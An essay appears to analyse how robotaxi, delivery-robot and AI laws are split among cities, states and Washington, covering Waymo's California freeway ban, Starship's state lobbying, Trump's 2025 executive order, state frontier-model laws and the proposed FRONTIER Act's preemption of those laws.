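Market size explains Waymo's presence in California better than the state's rules do. California requires permits and can restrict them, yet it has at least three of Waymo's 15 service areas. In August 2026 the state approved service in Sacramento and San Diego and across more of the Bay Area and Los Angeles (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego*). That October, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles of coverage across five areas, three of them in California (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

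Waymo also has its headquarters in California, so convenience may be part of the reason. One company and 15 areas are too few to separate the causes cleanly. Most likely, the law determines whether a company can enter a state at all, while the number of potential riders and the weather determine which of the places where it is allowed it chooses first.

### One state's order and everyone's freeways

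California restricted Waymo again on November 11, 2026, when the DMV barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes two incidents behind the order. Three Waymos drove into a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. Waymo said nobody was hurt in the construction zone.

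The order applied only in California, but Waymo stopped freeway driving everywhere. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists Phoenix, Miami and Austin as the other places that had freeway service. Uber had responded to a California order by moving its cars to Arizona, whereas Waymo gave up Arizona freeway rides that it could legally have kept.

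Waymo said it paused to evaluate its performance. It also had reason to be cautious, because a crash in a Phoenix work zone a week after California's finding would have been hard to defend in court. The pause may be short, since Waymo is working with California officials to resume freeway service. It had halted freeway rides in the state once before in 2026, also over safety problems.

### Texas rules out city regulation

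A company that dislikes local rules can also ask the state to forbid them. In 2017 the Texas Legislature passed Senate Bill 2205, under which a city or other local body "may not impose a franchise or other regulation" on the operation of automated vehicles. The bill passed the Senate 31 to 0 and the House 137 to 1.

The act allowed cars to drive with no person inside if they could obey traffic laws, carried a recording device, met federal safety standards, and were registered and insured. For traffic violations, the law treats the owner of the driving system as the driver. Supporters mainly argued that companies needed regulatory certainty to test in Texas, according to an analysis by the Texas House Research Organization.

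Austin therefore can't limit the number of robotaxis or keep them off particular streets. San Diego is in much the same position, even though California regulates the companies far more strictly than Texas does, because state agencies issue the permits there too. NACTO's *Robotaxis Aren't Coming, They're Here* (2026), a guide from an association of city transportation officials, says state or provincial law fully preempts many cities from regulating robotaxis.

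Texas has since become somewhat stricter. Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* (2026) reports that Texas and California recently adopted formal policies for driverless vehicles as companies moved from pilots to commercial service.

### Delivery robots and their lobbyist

Starship Technologies makes six-wheeled robots that carry groceries and meals along sidewalks. In early 2017 no state had a law about such robots, and it was unclear whether they counted as motor vehicles. Rankin (2017), in *Rolling robots could soon be making deliveries in Virginia*, reports that Virginia legislators "partnered" with Starship on bills to settle the question. The governor approved one on February 24, according to Starship's *Virginia Passes Pioneering State-Wide Legislation to Allow Personal Delivery Devices on Sidewalks* (2017).

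Idaho followed within weeks. The Spokesman-Review's *New bill would allow 'personal delivery robots' to roll down Idaho sidewalks* described the measure before a House committee as "a bill from Starship Technologies Inc." Starship also helped introduce Wisconsin's bill, which became law that June (Farber, 2017). In Utah, the company's David Catania helped the sponsor present the bill to a committee, which approved it 9 to 0 (Utah Legislature, 2018). Washington became the eighth state with such a law in 2019. Starship "played a key role", according to Washington State Wire's *Washington State passes law to allow personal delivery devices on sidewalks*.

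Starship's involvement is on record in at least five of the first eight states. This doesn't prove that the company wrote the final text, which would take a comparison of its drafts with the laws. Catania spoke for the company in Richmond, Boise and Salt Lake City, and Virginia is far from Idaho and Utah. A model that looked only for influence between neighboring states would have missed how the policy spread.

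At least 23 states had a law on delivery robots by the end of 2022, and 25 states and Washington, D.C., had one by September 2023. Few restrictions on AI have spread that far. The robot laws mostly allowed the robots to operate, and a company with a direct interest paid people to promote the laws in one state after another.

### Laws that fit the sponsor's robot

Carl Hansen of the robot maker Coco says in Smart Cities Dive that differences between state laws often depend on which company led the lobbying. The laws of 2017 and 2018 suited Starship's robot, which holds about 20 pounds of goods. Amazon and FedEx, whose robots had different uses, pushed for their own bills in 2019 and 2020. FedEx's model could carry 100 pounds.

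Wisconsin's law limited delivery robots to 80 pounds, while Pennsylvania's 2020 law allows 550. Manhattan Institute's *Legislators, Don’t Thwart Robot Delivery* argues that Virginia and Idaho inadvertently shut out some of Starship's potential rivals. A vendor that asks for a uniform state rule may gain an advantage over competitors as well as avoid city council restrictions.

Some legislators and governors resisted. In 2022 Governor Laura Kelly of Kansas vetoed a delivery robot bill because it did not specify who would enforce the rules or how much insurance the companies needed. The bill had also raised fears about couriers' jobs.

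### How much power cities kept

San Francisco restricted sidewalk robots in December 2017. Axios' *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"* calls this a ban, though the city later allowed at least one company to test a robot. Starship's campaign cannot have been a reaction to that vote, because Virginia, Idaho and Wisconsin had already passed their laws.

The earliest laws also left cities considerable power. Virginia's bills allowed delivery robots on any sidewalk unless a local government prohibited them. Government Technology's *Idaho House Panel Approves Bill Allowing Personal Robots on Sidewalks* (2017) reports that Idaho's local governments could still decide whether to allow the robots and how to regulate them. These laws changed the default, so a city that objected to the robots had to act to keep them out.

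Bauer, Funk and colleagues (2024) sorted the laws for the National League of Cities by how much they left to local governments as of September 2023, counting Washington, D.C., as a state:

| Local power over delivery robots | States | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wide power to regulate | 13 | Louisiana, where cities could ban the robots for public safety |
| Limited power | 12 | Wisconsin, where cities may ban them only from certain sidewalks and bike paths |
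| None | 1 | West Virginia |

Complete preemption was therefore rare, but cities can lose power when legislators revise a law. According to the Louisiana Legislature's summary, the state's 2026 revision replaced the local power to prohibit robots with a power to regulate them consistently with state law.

State permission did not guarantee that robots would operate. After Pennsylvania's law passed, Kiwibot tested robots in a Pittsburgh neighborhood from September to December 2021. It completed four deliveries to customers and 972 simulated ones. Cracked sidewalks and overgrown trees blocked the robots' way, and Kiwibot decided against a permanent service there because of the infrastructure. A similar test in Detroit produced 12 customer deliveries. A robot company gains little by moving from a strict city to a permissive one if the sidewalks are worse.

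### City councils and robotaxis in 2026

Cities have more reason to fight over robotaxis than over sidewalk robots, because robotaxis are heavier, faster and far more common. The Minneapolis council passed an ordinance requiring a human monitor in every driverless taxi, but Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it in October 2026, according to CBS News' *Minneapolis Mayor Jacob Frey vetoes driverless rideshare ordinance*. The requirement was close to a ban because it would have removed the main saving from driverless service. It would also have depended on monitors paying attention, which the monitor in Tempe had not done.

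Neighboring St. Paul chose a slower approach. MPR News' *St. Paul council members join Minneapolis in push for regulating driverless rideshare* (2026) describes a resolution that would have the planning commission study safety, data sharing and worker protections. It was introduced two weeks after Minneapolis was scheduled to vote. Minneapolis seems to have influenced St. Paul's council president, who took up the same subject but did not copy the text. Portland, Oregon, and New Orleans were also drafting ordinances by July.

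Waymo began opening its San Diego service to the public at the start of September. Two weeks later the city council, which could not regulate driverless cars itself, unanimously urged state leaders to let cities decide whether and how the cars operate, according to Voice of San Diego's *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo* (2026). Waymo kept expanding in the city. In November, Murga (2026) reported in *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* that local transportation officials were again asking for more control, after the freeway ban and an incident at a trolley station.

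San Francisco has taken its concerns about Waymo to the federal government. DiFeliciantonio (2026), in *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*, links the effort to traffic jams on July 4 and malfunctions during a power outage.

Washington, D.C., is not part of a state, so its council can write the whole law on robotaxis. One bill would legalize them but cap their number and tax operators 15 cents per mile, to stop empty cars from circling while they wait for riders. An empty car circling at 12 miles per hour would owe $1.80 an hour, so the tax would discourage circling only if an hour of parking cost less than the tax plus the other costs of driving.

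### Unions and rival companies

Companies want states to pass laws that expressly allow driverless service, but many states refused in 2026. Pluribus News' *Teamsters pump the brakes on autonomous vehicle bills* credits the Teamsters, a union representing many professional drivers, with helping defeat bills in Maryland, Minnesota, Missouri, Oregon, Virginia and Washington. Bloomberg Government's *Push for Driverless Car Legalization Stalls in States Nationwide* (2026) counted at least eight states where such bills had stalled by May, including New York. The unions raised concerns about jobs, road safety and local control.

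The companies want different laws. Uber, which once avoided a permit by leaving California, now lobbies for rules that would require networks to mix robotaxis with human drivers, so that Waymo doesn't get too far ahead. A New Jersey bill would effectively ban Tesla's robotaxis, which use only cameras, by requiring driverless cars to have cameras and at least two other kinds of sensor. Safety rules like this one, or the weight limits on delivery robots, can determine which vendor gets the market.

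### The unfinished federal rules

Traditionally, the federal government sets safety standards for vehicles, states license drivers, and cities manage streets. A driverless car combines the vehicle and the driver, so each level of government can plausibly claim the right to regulate it. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have barred states from regulating the design and performance of automated vehicles, but the Senate never voted on its own version. By mid-July 2026 Congress had not passed a law on driverless cars, although the Trump administration supports the industry.

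Federal agencies are rewriting old safety standards that assume a car has a steering wheel and pedals. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that they are also developing requirements for how driverless cars behave on the road. These requirements could extend federal law to driving itself, which states have regulated until now. NACTO warns that bills in Congress could take authority from both states and cities.

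### One state rule or many local ones

The best argument for a statewide rule is that cars cross city lines. A ride up Highway 101 from Burlingame to San Francisco passes through or beside Millbrae, San Bruno, South San Francisco and Brisbane. If only Brisbane required a human monitor, the car would need one for the whole trip or have to go around Brisbane. Few small cities could test driving software competently. Conflicting rules could also delay the benefits of automated driving. *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026), a law review article, says that automated driving might be safer than human driving and could serve people who can't drive.

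Companies also complain about a patchwork of rules, but some of their complaints are about differences between states, which overruling cities would not fix. Ritukar Vijay, head of the robot maker Ottonomy, told Smart Cities Dive that it would be "a nightmare to get all the states on the same page". If 25 states overruled their cities, they could still set 25 different weight and speed limits.

Cities reply that they bear the consequences of rules they did not write. Bauer and colleagues note that many state robot laws leave enforcement to local officers without funding it or requiring companies to share data with the city. A robot stuck on a curb ramp can block a wheelchair user, and the complaint goes to the city. Large fleets can crowd a street even if every car drives safely. *Regulating Robotaxis* recounts one author's ride in a Waymo that could not change lanes because another Waymo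 was beside it, with more ahead and behind.

California's freeway order shows that a state can respond to danger, but state regulators are less likely to deal with a blocked trolley platform or a jam after fireworks. States could keep control of vehicle safety but let cities manage curbs, crowded events and access to particular streets, and give them a right to the companies' data. The Louisiana revision comes close to this for delivery robots by letting cities regulate them but not ban them, though it leaves courts to decide when a local rule is so strict that it amounts to a ban.

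## The attempt to override state AI laws from Washington

Since 2025, Republicans in Congress and the White House have tried to override state AI laws, much as Texas used one bill to stop its cities from regulating driverless cars. Their attempts include a moratorium on state rules, an executive order, lawsuits, and bills that would replace some state rules with federal ones. By early December 2026, none had displaced a state AI law.

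### Two defeats in Congress

In 2025, Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's main budget bill. This was the easiest route because the Senate can pass this type of budget bill with a simple majority, while most bills need 60 of 100 votes to end debate. The Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove the moratorium, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center. The moratorium would have suspended state rules without creating federal ones, so its supporters in the Senate could not point to any protection their constituents would get in exchange.

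Republicans tried again that November to preempt state enforcement of AI laws (Quinlan, 2025). The Center for American Progress reports that House leaders were considering adding the language to the annual defense authorization bill. Thirty-two state attorneys general from both parties opposed any moratorium in a letter of November 25, citing scams, deepfakes and the dangers of AI to the mental health of children and older people (Orrick, 2025). Republican leaders then took preemption out of the defense bill. Senate Majority Leader John Thune called it "controversial", according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

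### What the executive order can do

Trump signed an executive order on December 11, 2025. Its text appears in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It complains of a patchwork of 50 regimes and names only one state law, Colorado's AI act. It gives instructions to several parts of the government:

- The attorney general must set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws.
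- The Department of Commerce must publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws within 90 days.
- Commerce must also make states on that list ineligible for part of their federal broadband money, as far as the law allows.
- Other agencies must consider giving discretionary grants only to states that have no such law or that agree not to enforce it while they receive the money.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt state ones.
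- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must explain when its ban on deceptive business practices preempts state laws.
- Two White House advisers must draft a bill for Congress.

The order does not cancel any state law, and a president has no general power to do so. Alan Butler, head of the privacy group EPIC, wrote that the president lacks the authority to "eliminate" state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Each item on the list works only if a court, Congress or an existing federal statute supports it.

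The broadband threat applies only to "non-deployment" funds, the money left over after states have paid for building networks. It also depends on the list of onerous laws, which Commerce was supposed to publish by March 11, 2026. After the Justice Department joined the lawsuit against Colorado in late April, Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* noted that Commerce had still not released the list. The delay also held up the FCC, whose 90 days start only when the list comes out.

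The order also says the two advisers' draft bill must leave states their power over certain subjects, including child safety, data centers and a state's own purchase and use of AI. This limit applies only to the bill, so it doesn't stop the task force from suing over a child safety law or Commerce from calling one onerous.

The White House published its recommendations to Congress on March 20, 2026. According to CSIS, they call for preempting existing and future state AI laws as part of a light federal framework.

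On July 1 the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on its policy statement. Its theory is that some state laws conflict with the federal ban on deception because they force companies to make a model's truthful output false. If a lender's software gives women lower scores because of patterns in old loan records, and a state law pushes the lender to correct this, the corrected scores could count as deceptive under the FTC's theory. But a credit score is a forecast, and it is hard to accuse a lender of deception if it openly explains how it calculates scores. EPIC told the FTC that it has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement doesn't bind courts, so a judge would have to accept the theory before a state law could be preempted.

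### The Justice Department in court

The Justice Department has supported at least two challenges to state AI laws, both brought by xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok. The order suggested two broad arguments for such cases: that state AI laws interfere with interstate commerce and that existing federal regulations preempt them. In Colorado, the Justice Department (2026) instead argued that the state's ban on algorithmic discrimination violated the Equal Protection Clause. Jenner & Block points out that the department's complaint does not mention effects on interstate commerce and that its press release does not mention the task force. An equal protection argument might work against other discrimination laws, but it would not work against a law that requires safety reports. Colorado replaced its act before any court ruled, so the case has set no precedent.

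The second case concerns a Minnesota law against "nudification", the use of AI to turn photos of people into fake sexual images. xAI argued that the law restricts far too much speech. On August 18 the Justice Department filed a statement supporting xAI's challenge, but took no side on whether the judge should block the law during the case, according to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026).

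On September 4, Judge Donovan Frank refused to block Minnesota's ban on AI nudification. *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) reports that he noted legislators had passed the law almost unanimously and that xAI had waited nearly three months to sue. CBS News adds that xAI had not shown a threat of irreparable harm. These findings concern whether the law should stay in force for now, so they do not settle whether it violates the First Amendment.

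xAI had adapted its product by then. Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*, reports that Grok worked differently in the state before the ruling. The company redesigned its product for one state and sued that state at the same time.

### Three state laws on frontier developers

California, New York and Illinois have laws regulating the companies that develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. These laws are the main target of the bills now in Congress.

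Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's first attempt, Senate Bill 1047, in September 2024. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and placed duties on companies that rent out computing power. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics also objected that its fixed threshold for coverage would become obsolete, and that it might catch routine models while missing smaller ones that more efficient training had made dangerous. State legislators then moved from liability toward transparency.

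Newsom signed a lighter bill, SB 53, in September 2025, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, the same month as Trump's order. Both require large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they assess and reduce the risk of a catastrophe, which state bills of this type usually define as more than 50 or 100 deaths, or more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report serious incidents, within 72 hours in New York and by a deadline that depends on the incident's severity in California.

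Illinois added a yearly outside audit requirement in July 2026. Legislators in New York and California had earlier considered mandatory outside evaluation. CSIS reports that New York removed the requirement after fierce opposition, and that California added it in July 2025 but took it out before passage. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* calls California the test bed for governing frontier models, but the audit requirement will be tested first in Illinois.

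Few states have followed. Illinois was the only one to pass a full frontier law in 2026, although Connecticut adopted the model's protection for whistleblowers at frontier developers, and only that part. Michigan and Massachusetts have similar bills. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026) still covered only three states.

Other states probably gain little by copying California's requirement that AI companies publish their safety frameworks, because people in those states can read the frameworks too. Chatbot laws are different. A company can show warnings only to users in California, so Ohio has to pass its own law to require them there. The prospect of federal preemption may also have discouraged legislators from spending a session on state AI laws.

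### Why a frontier developer gains little by moving

Uber could escape California's permit rule in 2016 by trucking its self-driving cars out of the state, because the rule covered driving on California roads. State frontier AI laws apply to companies based on their revenue and the computing power they used to train a model. A developer that moved its headquarters from San Francisco to Austin would still have trained the same model and would still sell it in California.

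The developer would have to stop selling in the three states, where about a fifth of Americans live, to avoid writing a document, reporting incidents and, in Illinois, paying for an audit. A company with revenue in the hundreds of millions of dollars would lose more by leaving those states than by complying.

A developer also can't easily comply with Illinois's audit rule in Illinois alone. xAI could change what Grok does for users in Minnesota, but companies don't train a separate model for Illinois, and an audit of a company's safety practices covers the model that everyone uses. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard everywhere, as many international companies did with the European Union's privacy law. If so, the Illinois legislature has in effect set an audit rule for the country, which is a large part of what the sponsors of preemption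 object to.

### Bills that replace state rules with federal ones

The politics changed in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House briefly considered requiring a government review of such models before release, but in June it settled for a voluntary review.

Days later, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would preempt, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on their use or deployment.

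Trahan's office said that the draft would "federalize" the three frontier laws, with state attorneys general helping to enforce the federal version. The draft would also displace a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarks in AI-generated content. Industry, labor and civil society groups objected to the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

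In July the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. They would have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. The largest would also have to give a federally licensed verifier ongoing access to their records.

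The June draft set the large-developer threshold at $500 million in yearly revenue and did not count spending. A startup with $100 million in revenue that had spent $3 billion on AI would have been exempt from the large-developer duties under that draft, but not under the July version. The FRONTIER Act also lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model for up to 90 days at a time if it poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and no state frontier law has a similar provision.

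| Proposal | State rules it would displace | Federal duties in exchange | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium (2025) | Most rules on AI | None | The Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| Great American AI Act (June 2026 draft) | Rules specifically on developing models, for three years | Safety frameworks for large frontier developers | Sponsors narrowed it into the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Developers' duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports | Safety frameworks, audits, incident reports, emergency orders | No House floor vote |
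| Trahan's revision (November 2026) | Only rules less protective than the federal ones | Those of the FRONTIER Act, subject to redrafting | Proposal for the next Congress |

The narrower preemption won over some critics. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes outside audits of AI companies, praised it in a statement on Capitol Releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objects to preemption and to the lack of a channel for whistleblowers to report violations.

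The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause is also unclear. It bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in the three areas. Read literally, that could cover only duties that states create after the act passes, which would leave the California, New York and Illinois laws in place. But the summary from Trahan's office gives those three laws as examples of what the clause targets, so if Congress passed that text, there would probably be a lawsuit over what "new" means.

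### Rules on developing a model and rules on using it

The June draft separates the development of AI from its use, which would spare nearly all city and state rules on face recognition, license plate readers, hiring software and driverless cars. The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* quotes the clause that protects state laws on activities "occurring upon or after the deployment" of a model. That would include a ban on police face searches, which regulates the police, and a notice requirement for companion chatbots, which people already use.

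Some rules do not fit neatly on either side of the line:

- New York's rent-software law covers software trained on data from several landlords. The landlord's use of a recommendation is deployment, but a rule about training data looks like a rule on development.
- California's second chatbot law requires companies to assess the risks to children. If they must do so before release, a company could argue that the state is regulating development.
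- Colorado's 2024 act required developers to document how they had tested for discrimination, which they would normally do before selling the product.

The word "specifically" would help states defend some of these laws, since general antitrust and consumer protection laws do not specifically regulate AI. Illinois's biometric privacy act would probably be safe for the same reason, even though it restricts the kind of data Clearview AI used to build its search engine.

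The FRONTIER Act avoids most of these disputes by listing three areas instead of applying one test to all AI law. It also expressly preserves general laws, rules for companies that deploy or use AI, protections for minors, and states' own purchasing rules. California's risk assessments for children would therefore survive. The state's training data law probably would too, because it isn't about catastrophic risk. The bill leaves open how broadly courts would read "developer". A company that trains a model and runs the chatbot built on it is both a developer and a deployer, so it would have reason to claim whichever role exempts it from a given state law.

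### After the midterm elections

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026). Technology stocks lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the election, which may partly reflect investors' fear of stricter rules. Unpassed bills lapse when the old Congress ends, so the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act will have to reintroduce it.

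Trahan published a new summary of the bill on November 19 that calls for "floor preemption", which would let stricter state laws stand, as the Clean Water Act does. This reverses the purpose of the 2025 moratorium. Illinois could keep its audit, and other states could go further.

Safety procedures are harder to rank than water standards, where a limit of three parts per billion is clearly stricter than five. Suppose the federal rule gave companies 15 days to report an incident but required a full account of the cause, while New York kept its 72-hour deadline and asked for less detail. Officials who want an early warning would call New York's rule more protective, while those who want to prevent the next incident might prefer the federal one. Broadband Breakfast raises the question of who would decide, and a bill that doesn't specify this would leave the decision to judges.

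Trump can still veto any bill, and Congress needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the veto favors light federal rules, since heavier ones would not survive. The veto also makes stalemate more likely, because Democratic leaders can block a vote on a bill that wipes out state laws and Trump can refuse to sign one that protects them. Klaassen and her co-authors expect the patchwork of state laws to continue even if the new Congress moves toward a federal standard.

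Congress had not moved quickly under Republican control either. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. A week later, 26 attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to write a comprehensive framework for AI development (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans*, 2026). Asking for federal rules doesn't contradict attorneys general's opposition to the moratorium in 2025, because they were objecting to the loss of state rules.

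### Companies and money

AI companies want different things from Washington. OpenAI, Meta and Google pressed for preemption in 2025, and xAI has challenged individual laws in court. Anthropic published a template for transparency rules, which it said "could be applied at the federal, state, or international level". CSIS compared the template with eight other frameworks and found it among the lightest. It was also the only one without measures to keep outsiders from stealing a model.

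A company can therefore support both a safety law and preemption, as long as the federal law requires roughly what the company already does. Preemption would help the largest developers more by preventing a stricter fourth state law than by freeing them from the three current ones.

*Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* cites a Forbes profile that put the lobbying fight over state AI laws at $150 million in late 2025. That figure includes both sides' spending, not just the industry's, and predates most of the midterm campaign. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a leading group on the states' side, draws on donors concerned with AI safety and ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state laws. Her later move to a federal floor that states could exceed may have been a response to that pressure, but the election also gave Democrats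 much less reason to concede preemption.

### Did federal pressure slow the states?

States passed fewer AI laws in the first half of 2026 than in the first half of 2025, and fewer states passed any, according to Tech Policy Press, which counts laws on data centers separately.

| | By July 1, 2025 | By end of 2025 | By July 1, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that enacted AI laws that year | 39 | 46 | 29 |
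| AI laws enacted that year | 121 | 159 | 109 |
| Average per enacting state | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.8 |

Part of the fall is due to legislative calendars, because Montana, Nevada, North Dakota and Texas hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years. If all four were among the 39 states in 2025, they account for four of the ten missing states and, at that year's average of about three laws each, would account for the entire drop of 12 laws. Federal pressure or something else would have to explain the other six or so states. The states that acted passed more laws each than before, which is hard to reconcile with a general reluctance to legislate.

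Tech Policy Press found little sign that pressure from Trump had kept states from acting, either because Republican legislatures deferred to him or because Democratic ones feared being sued. Either effect should have made one party's states less likely to act than the other's. By July, about 61 percent of the states under full Republican control had enacted an AI law (roughly 14 of 23), compared with 69 percent of those under full Democratic control (roughly 11 of 16). A change in one or two states would erase the difference.

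California and Texas account for the gap in broadband funding between states with and without a new AI law. States without one were due an average of $921 million under the program, against $742 million for states with one, as one would expect if states with more to lose had held back. Those averages count California, whose share works out at about $1.86 billion, as a state without a law because it had not yet acted by July. It passed a chatbot law in September, and moving it to the other group changes the averages to $874 million without a law and $780 million with one. (Tech Policy Press gives these two averages but assigns them to the wrong groups.) Texas was due about $3.3 billion, the most of any state, and had no regular session in 2026. Leaving it out as well lowers the average for states without a law to about $745 million, slightly less than for states with one.

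Even this test is crude, because the order threatens only the leftover funds, not the whole grant. A better test would use each state's leftover amount and compare only legislatures that met in both years.

The order may have influenced what states chose to regulate. In 2026 they concentrated on child safety, data centers and consumer protection, and the order leaves the first two to states. States passed 28 laws on data centers by July, about as many as the year before, but for the first time both Republican and Democratic states used these laws to restrict data centers and not just to grant tax breaks. But electricity bills and the deaths of teenagers give legislators strong reasons to act even without the order.

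The GW Regulatory Studies Center goes further and credits the order with rolling back or narrowing laws in Colorado, Utah and Texas. That cannot be right about Texas, where legislators narrowed and passed their AI bill in the first half of 2025, months before the order. Colorado's retreat also began before the order.

### The arguments over preemption

There are good reasons for national rules on how companies build frontier models. A company trains a model once, and people all over the country use it. If Illinois decides how the company's safety practices must be audited, residents of the other 49 states live with the consequences and may pay some of the cost, though they have no vote in Illinois. States could also impose conflicting duties. One might require developers to publish the details of dangerous tests, while another forbids it for security reasons. The federal government has access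 to intelligence about foreign attackers, and under the FRONTIER Act it could suspend a dangerous model everywhere at once. Rep. Jay Obernolte says in a statement from his office that developers need "clear rules of the road".

They are much weaker reasons for preempting laws on how AI is used. If Illinois bars AI from conducting therapy, the ban mainly affects people in Illinois, and residents who dislike it can vote against the legislators who passed it. Even the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, wants federal law to treat child safety and transparency rules differently from "Colorado-style ideological mandates".

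The complaint about a patchwork of 50 regimes is most accurate for laws on use, such as those on chatbots, where companies face many differing definitions and deadlines. But both House bills would leave most of those laws alone. They would displace the frontier laws, which only three states have acted on and which share definitions and core duties. The order's concern for startups doesn't apply to the frontier laws either, because their thresholds exclude nearly all startups. A supporter of preemption can answer that it is better to act before the patchwork exists, since other states could copy the Illinois audit with changes of their own.

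Opponents reply that Congress has had years to act and has passed nothing comparable. The federal bills take their main duties from California, New York and Illinois, so if the 2025 moratorium had passed, Congress might have had no working model to copy. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, says the June draft would turn the current floor into a ceiling and leave states unable to deal with new harms. Frontier models' capabilities changed enough in spring 2026 that the White House reconsidered its own position within weeks. A federal rule that froze state law for three years would have to account for several such changes in advance.

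Either House bill would leave states some tools, such as the consumer protection laws that the eight states used to sue OpenAI. *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) reports that the states accuse the company of marketing ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing. But suing after the fact is a poor remedy for the kind of catastrophe that frontier laws define.

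How much harm preemption would do therefore depends on the quality of the federal law that comes with it. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but judged it harmful on balance because of its sweeping preemption. The FRONTIER Act strikes a better balance because its preemption clause is narrower. Its federal duties overlap heavily with the state duties it would displace, and state attorneys general could enforce the federal duties if federal officials did not.

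A floor would remove Carson's objection, but companies would lose the single national standard, their main reason for accepting federal duties. As a compromise, Congress could write one set of federal rules on the subjects all three states already cover and add a savings clause naming the additions states may keep, such as audits and whistleblower protections. Developers would then know in advance which state rules they had to follow, and judges would not have to decide which of two reporting deadlines protects people more.
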